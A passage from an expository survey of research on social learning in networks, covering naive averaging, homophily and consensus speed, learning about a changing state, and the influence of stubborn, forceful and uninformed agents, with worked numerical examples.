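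The ring of seven has a different bottleneck. If everyone divides attention equally between themselves and the next person, each has an influence of 1/7. In the paper's example, person 1's signals are weak (one result occurs half the time in the first false state and a quarter of the time in the other states), while person 7's are very strong. The group therefore rejects the seventh false state about fifteen times as fast as the first. It needs roughly 370 rounds to reach odds of 1,000:1 against the first, because each round adds only one-seventh of the evidence in one of person 1's weak signals.

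Because the influence weights in the formula sum to 1, the group's learning speed is a weighted average of its members' informativeness. If all hundred members treat patients like Ida's, the sum is still 0.55, so in the long run the group's confidence grows no faster than that of one doctor working alone. Someone who saw all hundred patients every round would learn a hundred times as fast. The naive group does learn more steadily than a single doctor, since one doctor's run of bad luck has little effect on an average over a hundred. Talking to others is essential for people who cannot identify the truth by themselves, but it does little to speed up long-run learning for those who can.

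*Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) shows that belief in a false state decays at the same rate for everyone, from the best informed to the worst, under a version of the log-linear rule in which people share beliefs that already include their latest signals. In *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations* (2022), each person listens to just one randomly chosen neighbour per round, and the long-run speed of learning is the same as when everyone listens to all their neighbours. A plausible reason is that log-odds add up over time, so hearing a neighbour occasionally with a large weight has the same average effect as hearing them constantly with a small one.

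### When people listen less, or share less

People may pay less attention to others as they grow surer of themselves. Jadbabaie and colleagues warned that disagreement could then last forever, even in a strongly connected network. Molavi and colleagues studied how quickly attention can fall before learning fails. If the weight on neighbours in round t shrinks more slowly than 1/t, everyone still learns the truth under both the linear and log-linear rules. If it shrinks faster than 1/t^(1+1/δ), where δ is the number of steps between the two people farthest apart in the network, there are signals for which some people never make up their minds.

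In the simplest case, everyone hears everyone, so δ = 1 and the second threshold is 1/t². Suppose Ida is well informed and Jon depends on her. Her log-odds grow roughly in proportion to t. If Jon's weight on her is 1/tᵃ, his log-odds rise by about t × 1/tᵃ = t^(1−a) in round t. For a above 2, these gains have a finite sum, so his confidence levels off short of certainty. For a between 1 and 2, the sum keeps growing, but only like t^(2−a). With a = 1.5, his log-odds grow like the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling them takes four times as many rounds. In a longer chain, the loss occurs at every link, which is why the threshold is stricter when δ is large.

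A full belief is also a lot to communicate, particularly if there are many possible states, and people more often just name the answer they favour. JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, consider people who announce one state per round, drawn at random according to their beliefs, so that someone who is 70 per cent sure of A names A seven times in ten. They describe an earlier proof that if listeners plug these announcements into the 2012 rule as though they were full beliefs, they can fail to learn the truth even when the signals distinguish it from every other state. For example, if Ida is 99 per cent sure of the truth, she still names a false state about once in a hundred rounds. If Jon gives her announcements a weight of 1/2, his belief in that state then jumps to at least a half.

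JafariNodeh and colleagues restore learning with a different rule. Each person keeps a private belief based only on his or her own signals, and also counts how often each neighbour has named each state. The person's overall belief is a weighted geometric average of the private belief and these frequencies, rescaled to sum to 1. Everyone then learns the truth with probability 1 if the network is strongly connected and, for each pair of states, at least one person can tell them apart. The proof compares how fast private evidence and neighbours' influence can grow. Evidence against a false state that a person can recognise grows exponentially with time, while a neighbour who has named that state in every one of t rounds can favour it by a factor of at most t + 1. Neighbours therefore cannot keep people believing a false state that their own signals rule out, and these people's announcements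 gradually inform those who cannot rule it out themselves. The drawback is that people must remember a tally of everything each neighbour has said.

### When the truth keeps changing

All of these results assume that the truth doesn't change, so old evidence is as good as new. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, study a number that drifts, such as the typical wage for a new graduate. In each period, the number moves by a random amount and new people take over the positions in the network. Each of them sees a fresh signal and the previous period's estimates from neighbouring positions. The most that anyone can learn from neighbours is the truth as it stood one period ago, and the question is how close they come to that.

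In the paper's opening example, a perfectly informed source announces the current value every period. Many media outlets hear the announcement one period late and combine it with their own noisy signals about the current value. The public sees only the outlets' estimates, another period late. Suppose the value was 60 two periods ago and 62 one period ago. If all outlets have equally good signals and give them a weight of 1/2, the errors in those signals cancel, but the average estimate is 61 instead of 62. Adding more outlets does not remove this error, because they all use the same outdated announcement.

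Now let half the outlets have better signals, so that they give them a weight of 3/4, while the other half give theirs 1/4. The averages of the two groups are 61.5 and 60.5. A reader who understands how each group works can solve for the truth:

1.5 × 61.5 − 0.5 × 60.5 = 62.

The less precise group's estimate gets a negative weight because it is used to measure how much old information the other group's estimate contains. Naive readers always treat the estimates as independent evidence and give both positive weights, so their own estimates fall between 60.5 and 61.5.

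Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this holds far beyond the example. In large random networks where everyone has many neighbours with at least two different levels of signal quality, there is an equilibrium in which Bayesian agents come about as close to the previous period's truth as possible. This fails if all signals are equally precise. In networks where everyone hears everyone, the error then does not vanish however many people there are, and differences in network position are a poor substitute for differences in signal quality. Making one person's signal worse can therefore leave everyone better off, because the others can use that person's estimates to filter out old news.

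The effect also appears on real networks. Dasaratha and colleagues used maps of social ties in Indian villages to calculate how well villagers would learn in two cases. In the first, all signals had a variance of 2. In the second, half the households had signals with a variance of 3 and the rest had better signals, so that the total information stayed the same. Learning quality changed between the two cases by 6.5 times as much as it typically differs between village networks. The signals are invented, so the exercise measures how strong the mechanism is in realistic networks, but not how well the villagers actually learn.

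For naive learners the changing truth is a real setback, because more people no longer make up for bad arithmetic. Suppose that in an enormous group everyone gives weight w to their own new signal and 1 − w to the group's last average. Individual errors cancel, but the average still lags behind. If the truth moves by an amount with variance 1 in each period, the lag's variance E satisfies

E = (1 − w)² (E + 1).

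With w = 1/2, E is 1/3. With w = 1/10, E is about 4.3, so the group's average is a worse estimate of the current value than the previous period's exact value, which would have an error variance of 1. If the truth did not change, the "+ 1" would disappear and E would be zero. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that positive weights of this kind cannot remove the lag in any network, however large, as long as nobody relies almost entirely on their own signal.

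They also find that naive learners rely too much on one another. If everyone shifted a little weight from their neighbours' estimates to their own signals, everyone's estimates would eventually improve, because each person's estimate would give others more new information.

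## Does homophily prevent wisdom or only delay it?

When the truth changes over time, a group that pools its information slowly always lags behind it. Even when the truth is fixed, people may have to vote or invest before their opinions have settled. Homophily, the tendency of people to link disproportionately with others like themselves, is one of the main things that slow consensus. The sociologists Lazarsfeld and Merton coined the term in 1954, and researchers have since documented homophily by age, race, religion, profession and many other traits.

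Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, start from a disagreement about a factual question. In an American poll in October 2004, 47 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006 the figures were 41 and 7 per cent, so the gap had narrowed only from 38 points to 34. If it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would take eight or nine years to halve.

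### Speed and accuracy

Golub and Jackson show that a society can agree quickly or slowly, whether what it agrees on is true or false. The table uses four of their cases, with a weight of 99 per cent where they use an arbitrary number close to 1.

| Where everyone's attention goes | Speed | As the society grows |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to everyone | Consensus in one round | Wise |
| All to one person | Consensus in one round | Not wise |
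| 99 per cent to themselves, 1 per cent spread equally over everyone | Slow | Wise |
| 99 per cent to themselves, 1 per cent to one person | Slow | Not wise |

In both slow cases, the gap between any two people's beliefs shrinks by 1 per cent a round and takes 69 rounds to halve. The slow societies eventually reach exactly the same beliefs as the corresponding fast ones.

### How fast disagreement fades

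Ann, Ben and Cal, who stand in a line, started at 42, 72 and 66 and were heading for about 61.7. Their disagreement has two parts. Cal is 24 above Ann, and Ben is 18 above the midpoint between them. In each round Ann and Cal both move halfway towards Ben, so the gap between them halves, from 24 to 12 to 6. Ben's gap from their midpoint shrinks to a sixth of its size each round and changes sign, going from 18 to −3 to 0.5. After a few rounds nearly all the remaining disagreement is between Ann and Cal, so the total roughly halves every round.

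These shrinking factors are eigenvalues of the trust matrix. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to complete agreement, which averaging leaves unchanged. The second largest, ignoring its sign, is the share of disagreement left after each round, once the parts that fade faster have gone. For Ann, Ben and Cal it is 1/2.

Golub and Jackson turn this share into a time. Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the consensus time be the number of rounds until opinions are within a distance ε of the consensus, from the worst starting opinions. If links are mutual, attention is equal and the second eigenvalue is λ, the consensus time is at most

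log(1/ε) / log(1/λ), rounded up.

Ann, Ben and Cal therefore need at most 7 rounds to get within 0.01 of their consensus. This distance is a root mean square that gives more weight to people with more links, so a few individuals may still be further away.

### Measuring homophily

The second eigenvalue of a large network is hard to judge by inspection. Golub and Jackson's main technical result is that, in a large random network with groups, only the pattern of links between the groups matters for it. In their model everyone belongs to a group, and the chance that two people are linked depends only on which groups they belong to. Links are mutual, and people divide their attention equally among those they are linked to.

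The simplest version is the islands model, which has m groups of equal size. Two people in the same group are linked with probability p_s and two people in different groups with a lower probability p_d. If p is the average of these probabilities over all pairs, homophily is

h = (p_s − p_d) / (m × p).

It is 0 if people ignore group membership and 1 if they link only within their group. It equals an older index by the sociologist James Coleman, which compares the share of a person's links that stay inside the group with the share expected by chance.

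With two equal groups and same-group links three times as likely as cross-group links, three quarters of a person's friends are in their own group. Setting p_d to 1, the formula gives h = 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, which is also the share of the gap between the groups that remains after each round. If one group averages 50 and the other 70, the first moves to ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 70 = 55 and the second to 65, so the gap falls from 20 to 10. If same-group links are nineteen times as likely, 95 per cent of a person's friends are in their own group, h is 0.9 and the gap falls only to 18.

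The same bias has less effect in a society with more groups. With ten equal groups and same-group links still three times as likely, only a quarter of a person's friends are in their own group and h is about 0.17.

Golub and Jackson define spectral homophily for groups of different sizes and arbitrary biases. It is the second-largest eigenvalue of a small trust matrix in which each row gives the expected shares of one group's links that go to each group. In the islands model it equals h. They prove that the second-largest eigenvalue of the full network converges to spectral homophily as the society grows.

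If all groups have the same expected total of links, a lower bound on spectral homophily can be calculated without eigenvalues. For any division of society into two halves, the bound is the share of links that stay within a half minus the share that cross between them. If 90 per cent of links stay within the halves, spectral homophily is at least 0.8. *Network Structure and the Speed of Learning* (Golub and Jackson 2011) applies the same idea directly to individuals and their links, without any information about groups. Randomly shuffling the labels "Republican" and "Democrat" would not change the delay, because the delay comes from the split in the network.

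### How long does a divided society take?

For large random networks of this kind, Golub and Jackson prove that, with a probability approaching 1, the consensus time is within a factor of two of

log n / log(1/h),

where n is the number of people and h is spectral homophily.

| Same-group links, two equal groups | h | Rounds, 1,000 people | Rounds, 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
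| 19 times as likely | 0.9 | 66 | 131 |
| 199 times as likely | 0.99 | 687 | 1,375 |

The gap between the groups is multiplied by h each round, and the formula gives the number of rounds it takes to shrink to 1/n of its original size. Differences within a group hardly matter, because each person listens to many others and members of the same group have a similar mix of friends. In a large network, one round therefore brings the members of a group almost to the same opinion.

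Population size affects the time to consensus only because Golub and Jackson demand more precision in larger societies. One person's first opinion moves the consensus by about 1/n, and they measure the time until even that small effect has reached everyone. For a fixed precision, population size hardly matters. Opinions get within 0.01 of the consensus in at most about 7 rounds if h is 0.5 and about 44 if it is 0.9, whether there are a thousand people or a million.

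The number of friends people have doesn't appear in the formula either. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) gives the example of a woman with nine friends of her own type and one of another. If she had eighteen and two instead, the other type would still supply 10 per cent of what she hears, so her beliefs would move towards those of the rest of society no faster than before.

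Adding friends only from one's own group lengthens the delay. In a society of a thousand people split into two equal groups, where everyone has ten friends in their own group and one in the other, the formula gives about 34 rounds. If everyone has a hundred friends in their own group and still one in the other, it gives about 345.

Homophily, by contrast, has almost no effect on how fast rumours spread. A person needs to hear a piece of news from only one friend, however many others have not heard it, so its speed depends on how many steps it has to travel. In the same kind of random network, the average number of steps between two people is about log n / log d, where n is the number of people and d is the average number of friends, and this barely changes with homophily. In a society of a million, raising the number of friends from 32 to 1,000 cuts the distance from about four steps to two.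 Golub and Jackson point out that social networking software that makes it easier to find people like oneself would make news travel faster but consensus take longer, because people would have more links and a larger share of them would be to their own type.

The theorem has four conditions:

- everyone's expected number of links grows faster than the square of log n,
- every group keeps at least some fixed share of the population,
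- homophily stays away from both 0 and 1, and
- the largest link probability between or within groups is never more than a fixed multiple of the smallest, leaving aside pairs of groups that never link.

The first is the most demanding. The square of log n is about 48 for a thousand people and 191 for a million, and the number of links per person has to become much larger than that. Few people seriously weigh the opinions of so many friends.

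### Why a divided society can still be wise

Influence in these networks is again each person's share of all links. Under the four conditions, nobody's expected number of links is more than a fixed multiple of anyone else's, and in a dense random network the actual numbers are close to the expected ones. The largest influence weight is therefore at most some constant divided by n, so it tends to zero as the society grows, as wisdom requires. Homophily changes whom people are linked to without concentrating links on a few of them. At any fixed level below 1, it therefore delays the consensus but does not stop it from being accurate.

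Even the delay is often harmless if people's errors are independent and unbiased, as the standard model assumes. Suppose two groups of 500 people receive signals with a standard deviation of 10. The two group averages will typically differ by about 0.6, and each will be within about 0.5 of the truth. After a few rounds of talk within the groups, nearly everyone is close to the right answer, although the small remaining difference between the groups may take hundreds of rounds to disappear. Consensus time makes the delay look much worse because it is calculated from the worst starting opinions, with the two groups far apart.

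As h approaches 1, the consensus time grows without limit, roughly like log n / (1 − h). At h = 1 the groups have no links with each other and never need to agree. If both groups keep growing and their signals are unbiased, each will still find the truth by itself. If their signals have different biases, the groups will disagree permanently. Golub and Jackson leave open the case in which h rises towards 1 as the society grows, because the outcome depends on how fast h rises and the network may become disconnected.

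Homophily does the most damage when groups start out with different biases that would cancel if the groups talked. Each group's weight in the consensus is proportional to its total number of links, so whether the biases cancel also depends on which group has more links.

### A vote taken too early

Golub and Jackson apply this to an election. Each person wants to vote for the better of two policies and has one signal that points to one of them. After some rounds of talking, people vote for the policy they think is more likely to be better. The correct signals are unevenly spread between a majority group and a minority group.

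Suppose the majority makes up 60 per cent of the population and only 40 per cent of its members have the correct signal. If 55 per cent of the whole population have the correct signal, 77.5 per cent of the minority must have it. Everyone has the same expected number of links, so the consensus approaches 0.55, the share of correct signals, and everyone eventually votes correctly. A vote before any discussion also gives the right result, by 55 per cent to 45.

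Trouble starts after one round of talk. Majority members hear mostly one another, and most of them have the wrong signal, so nearly all of them now lean the wrong way. Before they talked, 40 per cent of them would have voted correctly. Now almost none would, and the wrong policy wins by 60 per cent to 40. In round t the average belief of the majority in the better policy is

0.55 − 0.15 × hᵗ.

| After round | Majority's belief, h = 0.5 | Majority's belief, h = 0.9 |
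|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.498 |
| 11 | 0.550 | 0.503 |

The majority votes correctly after 2 rounds if h is 0.5 and after 11 if h is 0.9. Without homophily, a single round would bring everyone to 0.55. The minority's belief falls from 0.775 towards 0.55, so its members vote correctly throughout.

The correct outcome depends on the assumption that everyone has the same number of links. If majority members had twice as many links as minority members, the majority's weight in the consensus would rise from 60 to 75 per cent. The consensus would then be 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.775, or about 0.494, and the whole society would vote for the wrong policy however long it talked. Some imbalance of this kind is likely, because people who prefer their own type can make more friends if they belong to the larger group. This is consistent with the theorem about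 vanishing influence, which assumes that signals are unbiased, whereas here a group with a shared bias has a large influence even though each member has little.

### Friendships in real schools

Real friendship networks are small and sparse, and researchers don't observe every trait that brings friends together. Golub and Jackson therefore tested the formula on the friendships of American high school students in *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?* (2012). The data come from a large 1994–95 survey that asked students to name up to five close male friends and up to five close female friends. Golub and Jackson linked two students if either had named the other. They simulated the averaging rule on each school's network and estimated how many rounds it took to reach consensus from the worst starting opinions. They compared the result with the school's spectral homophily, treating each combination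 of grade, sex and race as a group.

The test covered 82 schools with 48,065 students, an average of 586 each. To measure the speed of consensus, the times were converted into implied shares of disagreement surviving each round. Spectral homophily explained about 52 per cent of the variation in speed. The simpler islands measure explained only 23 per cent, or 25 per cent when students were grouped by grade alone.

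Explaining half the variation with three crude traits is a respectable result, but the formula gave times much shorter than the actual ones. If the formula were exactly right, the surviving share would equal homophily. The line that Golub and Jackson fitted puts it at 0.56 plus 0.43 times homophily. For a school of average size with a homophily of 0.5, the fitted line implies about 25 rounds, while the formula gives 9.

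Golub and Jackson's explanation is that people also choose friends by traits missing from the survey data, such as interests, after-school activities and family income. They prove that in a version of the islands model with hidden subgroups, true homophily equals measured homophily plus a constant. Having few friends probably also contributes. In a random network where everyone has ten friends and no preference for any type, about 0.6 of the slowest-fading disagreement survives each round, but the formula assumes that people have so many friends that this source of delay disappears.

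They also left out two schools where consensus took several thousand rounds, because the computation was too slow. The fit therefore excludes the most extreme delays. Since the opinions were simulated, the test covers only the networks, not whether students really form opinions by averaging.

### Learning from friends' results

People learn from friends by watching what happens to those who try something, as well as by averaging opinions. When they learn by watching, the number of friends matters a great deal. Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, study a choice between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as going to university. Each generation sees what its friends in the previous generation chose, what it cost them and whether they came out ahead, then updates its beliefs by Bayes'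 rule.

Similar friends are useful because their results are relevant. Someone from a poor family learns little from seeing a rich friend do well at university, since the friend might have prospered even if the degree were worth nothing. But friends who are all alike may all avoid the risky option, and then nobody in the group learns whether it pays, so they keep to the safe one. Aybas and Jackson call this sample herding.

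Suppose university is in fact worthwhile, and there are two groups, greens and blues. It is costly for 60 per cent of greens and 30 per cent of blues. Blues who face a cost go anyway, unless they see it turn out badly. Greens who face a cost go only if at least one friend who also faced a cost went and came out ahead. If a green has d friends, a fraction h of them green on average, the share of these greens who go is

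g_new = 1 − (1 − [h × 0.6 × g + (1 − h) × 0.3])ᵈ,

where g is the share who went in the previous generation. The bracket is the chance that any one friend provides useful evidence. The table gives the share in the long run.

| Share of greens' friends who are green | One friend | Five friends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% |
| Half | 21% | 94% |
| Nine in ten | 7% | 98% |

A blue friend provides useful evidence with probability 0.3 and a green friend with probability 0.6 × g, where g is the share of greens facing a cost who already go. Green friends are therefore more useful only if g is above one half. When each person has one friend, g never gets that high. When each has five, it does, and greens then learn more by watching other greens.

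Aybas and Jackson calculate the number of friends at which homophily turns from harmful to helpful for the greens. The number is just under 2 if 60 per cent of greens and 30 per cent of blues face a cost, and a little over 10 if the shares are 15 and 10 per cent. If the cost is at least as common among blues as among greens, homophily never helps the greens. They conclude that a group that has rarely tried something gains most from outside mentors at first, and from mentors within the group once enough members have tried it.

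Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion about density. In their model, Bayesian agents with different preferences act one after another, each observing some of those who acted earlier. In sparse networks, diverse preferences harm learning and homophily may improve it substantially. In dense networks, they find that diverse preferences help, because they make a person's observations more independent of one another.

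The two results are compatible because the models differ in where information comes from. In Lobel and Sadler's model, as Aybas and Jackson describe it, people receive the same signals however dense the network is, and density affects only how well others can interpret them. A person with few connections is better off if those connections have similar preferences, because their choices are then easier to interpret. In Aybas and Jackson's model, evidence exists only if somebody takes the risk, so a sparse, homophilous network may leave a group with no evidence to interpret.

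### When like-minded people share a lot of evidence

If people pass on the evidence itself, listeners can tell whether a piece is new, which removes the double counting behind naive learning. Homophily can still do harm, according to Stein, Cruz and colleagues' *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026). They simulated groups of 100 people trying to work out which of two states, A or B, is true. Each person starts with one piece of evidence that points to A or B and has a known probability of being right, about 59 per cent on average, so a sizeable minority starts out on the wrong side.

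In each round, each person meets a partner, who is more likely to hold similar beliefs when homophily is higher. The partner passes on up to k pieces of evidence, split between the two sides in proportion to the partner's current belief, and picks the best evidence for each side. For example, someone 80 per cent sure of A who can pass on ten pieces gives eight for A and two for B. The listener updates by Bayes' rule on each new piece.

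With little homophily and a large k, everyone converged on the truth. With strong homophily and a large k, the group split into two confident camps, one of which was wrong. When k was small, beliefs ended up moderately accurate whatever the level of homophily.

On the whole, more sharing was not harmful. Stein and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first beliefs towards certainty in the truth, relative to how far they could have moved. At average homophily, raising k by one standard deviation raised the group's average gain by 0.22 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of homophily reduced that benefit by 0.16, so it disappeared only when homophily was well above average. For people who started on the wrong side, the benefit of a larger k was smaller, at 0.17 with average homophily, and it was zero when homophily was one standard deviation above average. Even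 in the worst conditions, talk usually brought some gain.

The paper's title overstates how Bayesian these people are. They handle each piece of evidence correctly but ignore how it was chosen. Someone convinced of B mostly passes on evidence for B, and a fully Bayesian agent would allow for that selection before counting eight such pieces as eight independent reasons.

Homophily is also more dangerous in the simulation than in Golub and Jackson's model. In their model, links are fixed, so each person keeps giving a constant share of their attention to the other camp, and the gap must eventually close. In the simulation, people choose partners by their current beliefs, so the camps talk to each other less as they drift apart. That could turn a delay into a permanent split, but the simulations cannot show whether it does. Each run ended after 1,000 interactions in a row without anyone changing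 sides, so a split that would have closed later was counted as permanent.

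## What do stubborn, fake and uninformed participants do to the outcome?

Homophily at a fixed level only delays consensus, because everyone still listens to the other side a little. A single person who stops listening altogether does far more damage. Stubborn agents influence others but never, or hardly ever, change their own opinions. They may be zealots, paid campaigners or bots, which are programs that post the same opinion repeatedly.

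### One participant who never updates

Suppose a bot takes Cal's place at the end of the line and repeats 90 in every round. Ann and Ben start at 42 and 72, as before, and keep averaging.

| | Ann | Ben | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 42 | 72 | 90 |
| After round 1 | 57 | 68 | 90 |
| After round 2 | 62.5 | 71.7 | 90 |
| After round 3 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 90 |
| After round 10 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 90 |
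| After round 20 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90 |

From round 1 on, each person's distance from 90 shrinks by a sixth per round, so both converge to 90. The bot has all the influence in this position, where the honest Cal had 2/7.

Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics*, prove that a lone stubborn agent also draws everyone to his opinion in every finite connected network with mutual links. He is a closed group of one, and everyone else can hear him directly or through others. He is therefore the network's only smallest closed group, and people outside such a group have no influence on the final opinions. This gives him all the influence, whereas a prominent group has only a share.

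The number of followers a stubborn participant has affects only how long the others take to converge on his opinion. Suppose 1,000 people all hear one another equally and one of them is a bot. The others' distance from its opinion shrinks by a thousandth per round, so ten rounds of talk move them 1 per cent of the way. If the bot is in Hana's place, at the hub of her network, everyone gives it half their attention and ten rounds move them 99.9 per cent of the way. A bot that gets little attention therefore has almost no effect on a large group that talks only briefly.

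If two stubborn agents disagree, there is no consensus. When five people stand in a row and the two at the ends are stuck at 40 and 80, the three between them settle at 50, 60 and 70, whatever they thought at first. Amir and colleagues credit Ghaderi and Srikant, among others, with relating such final opinions to the random walk that also yields the influence weights. Your final opinion weights each stubborn agent by the chance that a walk starting from you reaches that agent before any other stubborn agent.

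A participant can do similar damage without being stubborn. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are all honest, but Ben hears the other two's opinions as 1 higher than they are. He gives each of them a third of his attention, so his opinion comes out 2/3 too high each round. He has 3/7 of the influence, so the group's weighted average rises by 2/7 per round without limit. Amir and colleagues show that one person who mishears others, however slightly, can push the group to any opinion if the error varies in the right way.

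New evidence only partly offsets a stubborn participant's influence. Ida kept receiving personal signals, each strong enough to make her certain, but Jon's fixed belief still held hers at 90 per cent.

### Forceful agents, who sometimes listen

Few real people ignore everyone. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models "forceful" agents, who sway others but are only sometimes swayed in return. People in the model meet in random pairs. In some meetings, both move to the midpoint between their opinions. In others, a forceful agent keeps his opinion and the other person moves at least halfway towards it.

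If every meeting is two-way, the group's average never changes, so everyone ends up at the simple average of the initial opinions. Popular people have no extra influence, because they also adjust their own opinions at every meeting. With forceful agents, the group still reaches a consensus with probability 1, as long as the network is strongly connected and even the forceful agents are sometimes influenced by others. But the opinion they agree on depends on the order in which people meet.

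Suppose Dora starts at 40 and Eli at 80, and half of their meetings are one-way, with Dora moving to the midpoint and Eli staying put. At their first two-way meeting, both move to the midpoint and agree. They agree on 60 with probability 1/2, on 70 with probability 1/4, on 75 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average is 66.7, which is two thirds of the way from Dora's starting point to Eli's, so Eli has two thirds of the influence on average. If only one meeting in ten is two-way, he has ten elevenths.

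The same calculation works in any connected network with one forceful agent. If he gives way in one out of every r meetings with each person he meets, the others always meet him halfway, and everyone else's meetings are two-way, his expected influence is

r / (r + n − 1),

which is r times anyone else's. In a group of 101, an agent who gives way one time in ten has 9 per cent of the influence, and one who gives way one time in a hundred has half. In a society of a million, giving way one time in ten leaves him with about a thousandth of 1 per cent. The stubborn agent is the case where r is infinite.

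Acemoglu and colleagues derived a bound that covers several forceful agents and any pattern of meetings. Let w_i be person i's expected influence, F the chance that the next meeting is one-way, and λ the second eigenvalue of the network per meeting, calculated as if all meetings were two-way. Then

√((w_1 − 1/n)² + … + (w_n − 1/n)²) ≤ F / (1 − λ).

The right side is small when one-way meetings are rare or opinions mix quickly. In a well-mixed society, forceful agents hear from everyone else before their own views have spread far. In a clustered society, they may hear mainly from people they have already influenced.

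The paper concludes from this bound that misinformation disappears as a society grows if the network stays well connected and has a fixed number of forceful agents, each with a limited total influence. The bound is too loose to establish that. Suppose 1,000 people all meet one another equally often, and one of them gives way only in the meetings he initiates. His influence is 0.2 per cent, but F/(1 − λ) is 0.999, about as large as the left side of the bound can be. The conclusion also requires that forceful agents don't listen less and less as the society grows, because an agent whose r rises in proportion to n keeps a fixed share of the influence.

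The agent's position matters if he is forceful towards some people and not others. In the paper's example, six people form two clusters of three joined by a single bridge. Only one person is forceful, and he sometimes sways one other person without changing his own opinion. If the bridge connects these two, each person in the forceful agent's cluster has 21 per cent of the influence and each person in the other cluster has 12.5 per cent. His neighbours gain as much as he does, although they are not forceful, because the three keep averaging their opinions with one another. If the two are in the same cluster, the forceful agent has 20 per cent, the person he sways has 14, and the other four have 17 each.

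These forceful agents have no agenda and start with ordinary opinions. They do harm because their opinions get too much weight. The paper leaves out people who know the truth and push others away from it.

### Rounding opinions to a grid

Amir and colleagues propose a repair for stubborn agents that requires little of participants. People express opinions only in multiples of 1/m, as they might quote a price to the nearest pound. Each person rounds the opinions she hears to the nearest multiple, averages them, and rounds the result the same way. If a number falls exactly between two multiples, she takes the one closer to her current opinion.

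Rounding can stop a bot's influence from spreading. In a long line of people who all start at 60, a bot at one end repeats 64. Everyone adopts the average of their two neighbours, rounded to a whole number. The first person moves to 62 and the second to 61. The third now averages 61 and 60 to get 60.5 and stays at 60. The first averages 64 and 61 to get 62.5 and stays at 62, after which nobody moves.

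| Opinions rounded to | People whom the bot ever moves |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 2 |
| Tenths | 8 |
| Hundredths | 27 |
| No rounding | Everyone |

A finer grid extends the bot's reach, but a coarse one can stop honest people from updating before they have finished pooling their information, leaving them in disagreement. If half of the line holds 60 and the other half 61, rounding keeps everyone where they are, whereas ordinary averaging would bring them together.

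The paper's main theorem shows that one grid can handle both problems in a large enough network. For any margin of error and any probability below 1, some grid is fine enough that, with that probability, all but a limited number of people end up within that margin of the truth. This still holds with a bounded number of adversaries, who may change their opinions however they like. Rounding also removes any mishearing smaller than half a grid step, so Ben's error of 1 would vanish if everyone spoke in multiples of 5.

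The proof has two stages. In the first, the rounded opinions stay close to those that ordinary averaging would produce, because rounding adds at most a small error per round. The end of this stage is chosen so that ordinary averaging has by then brought people far from the adversaries close to the truth. The second stage uses a weighted sum of the squared differences between neighbours' opinions in successive rounds. This sum can only fall, and every change of opinion lowers it by at least a minimum amount. It is already small when the second stage begins, so opinions can change very little after that. A false opinion therefore has limited time to spread and can travel only a limited distance.

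Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, had proved much the same for people who ignore differences smaller than some tolerance. The result seems to depend essentially on people no longer reacting to tiny disagreements, which is plausible.

The theorem's condition on the network is harder to accept. Everyone must have a limited number of links, and the number of people within r steps of anyone must grow more slowly than exp(r^α) for every α above zero. Lines and street grids meet this condition, but branching trees do not, and the paper acknowledges that it also excludes small-world networks, where a few steps connect any two people. Most measured social networks are small-world networks. In a village where most households are within three steps of one another, a bot confined to a radius of three steps could still reach most households.

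### One Bayesian among the averagers

In *Does one Bayesian make a difference?*, Mueller-Frank (2014) studied groups in which some people average opinions and others, called Bayesians, draw correct inferences. He found that in a finite network made up entirely of averagers, nobody combines the group's private information perfectly. If a strongly connected network includes at least one Bayesian, everyone does so, averagers included, except in coincidental cases.

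Suppose Ann is Bayesian and Ben and Cal are naive. Ann works out Cal's signal from Ben's first two opinions, as she did when all three were Bayesian. She then moves to the best estimate, 60, and stays there. By then Ben is at 62 and Cal at 64.5. Ann is now in effect a stubborn agent, and the others drift towards her as they would towards a bot. By round 10 Ben is at 60.6 and Cal at 60.9. If Ann had not inferred Cal's signal, all three would have settled at 61.7.

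Ann still needs to know the others' links and weights, but averagers are easier to predict than other Bayesian agents. She also has to be the only person who stops changing her opinion. If the group also contained a bot, the averagers would settle somewhere between her estimate and the bot's opinion.

### People who start with no opinion

On many questions, most people start with no opinion. For example, few villagers know that microcredit loans exist before a lender opens a branch nearby. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends the averaging model to this case. Only k people, the seeds, receive a signal. In each round, people average the opinions they hear with their own, if they have one, and ignore neighbours who have none. Someone without an opinion who hears just one informed neighbour therefore adopts that neighbour's opinion.

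Each seed's news spreads until it meets news from another seed, which divides the network into territories of people who are closer to one seed than to any other. Everyone in a territory starts with that seed's signal, and the group then behaves like any other group of naive learners. If links are mutual and people weigh all their neighbours equally, a seed's influence is roughly its territory's share of all links. This is approximate because people near a border begin averaging before all their neighbours have heard anything.

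In a ring of 100 people with seeds at positions 0, 10 and 50, the borders between territories lie halfway between neighbouring seeds. The territories contain about 30, 25 and 45 people, and the seeds have about the same percentages of the influence. The third seed has the most influence because it has more uninformed people around it, even though it has no more friends than the others.

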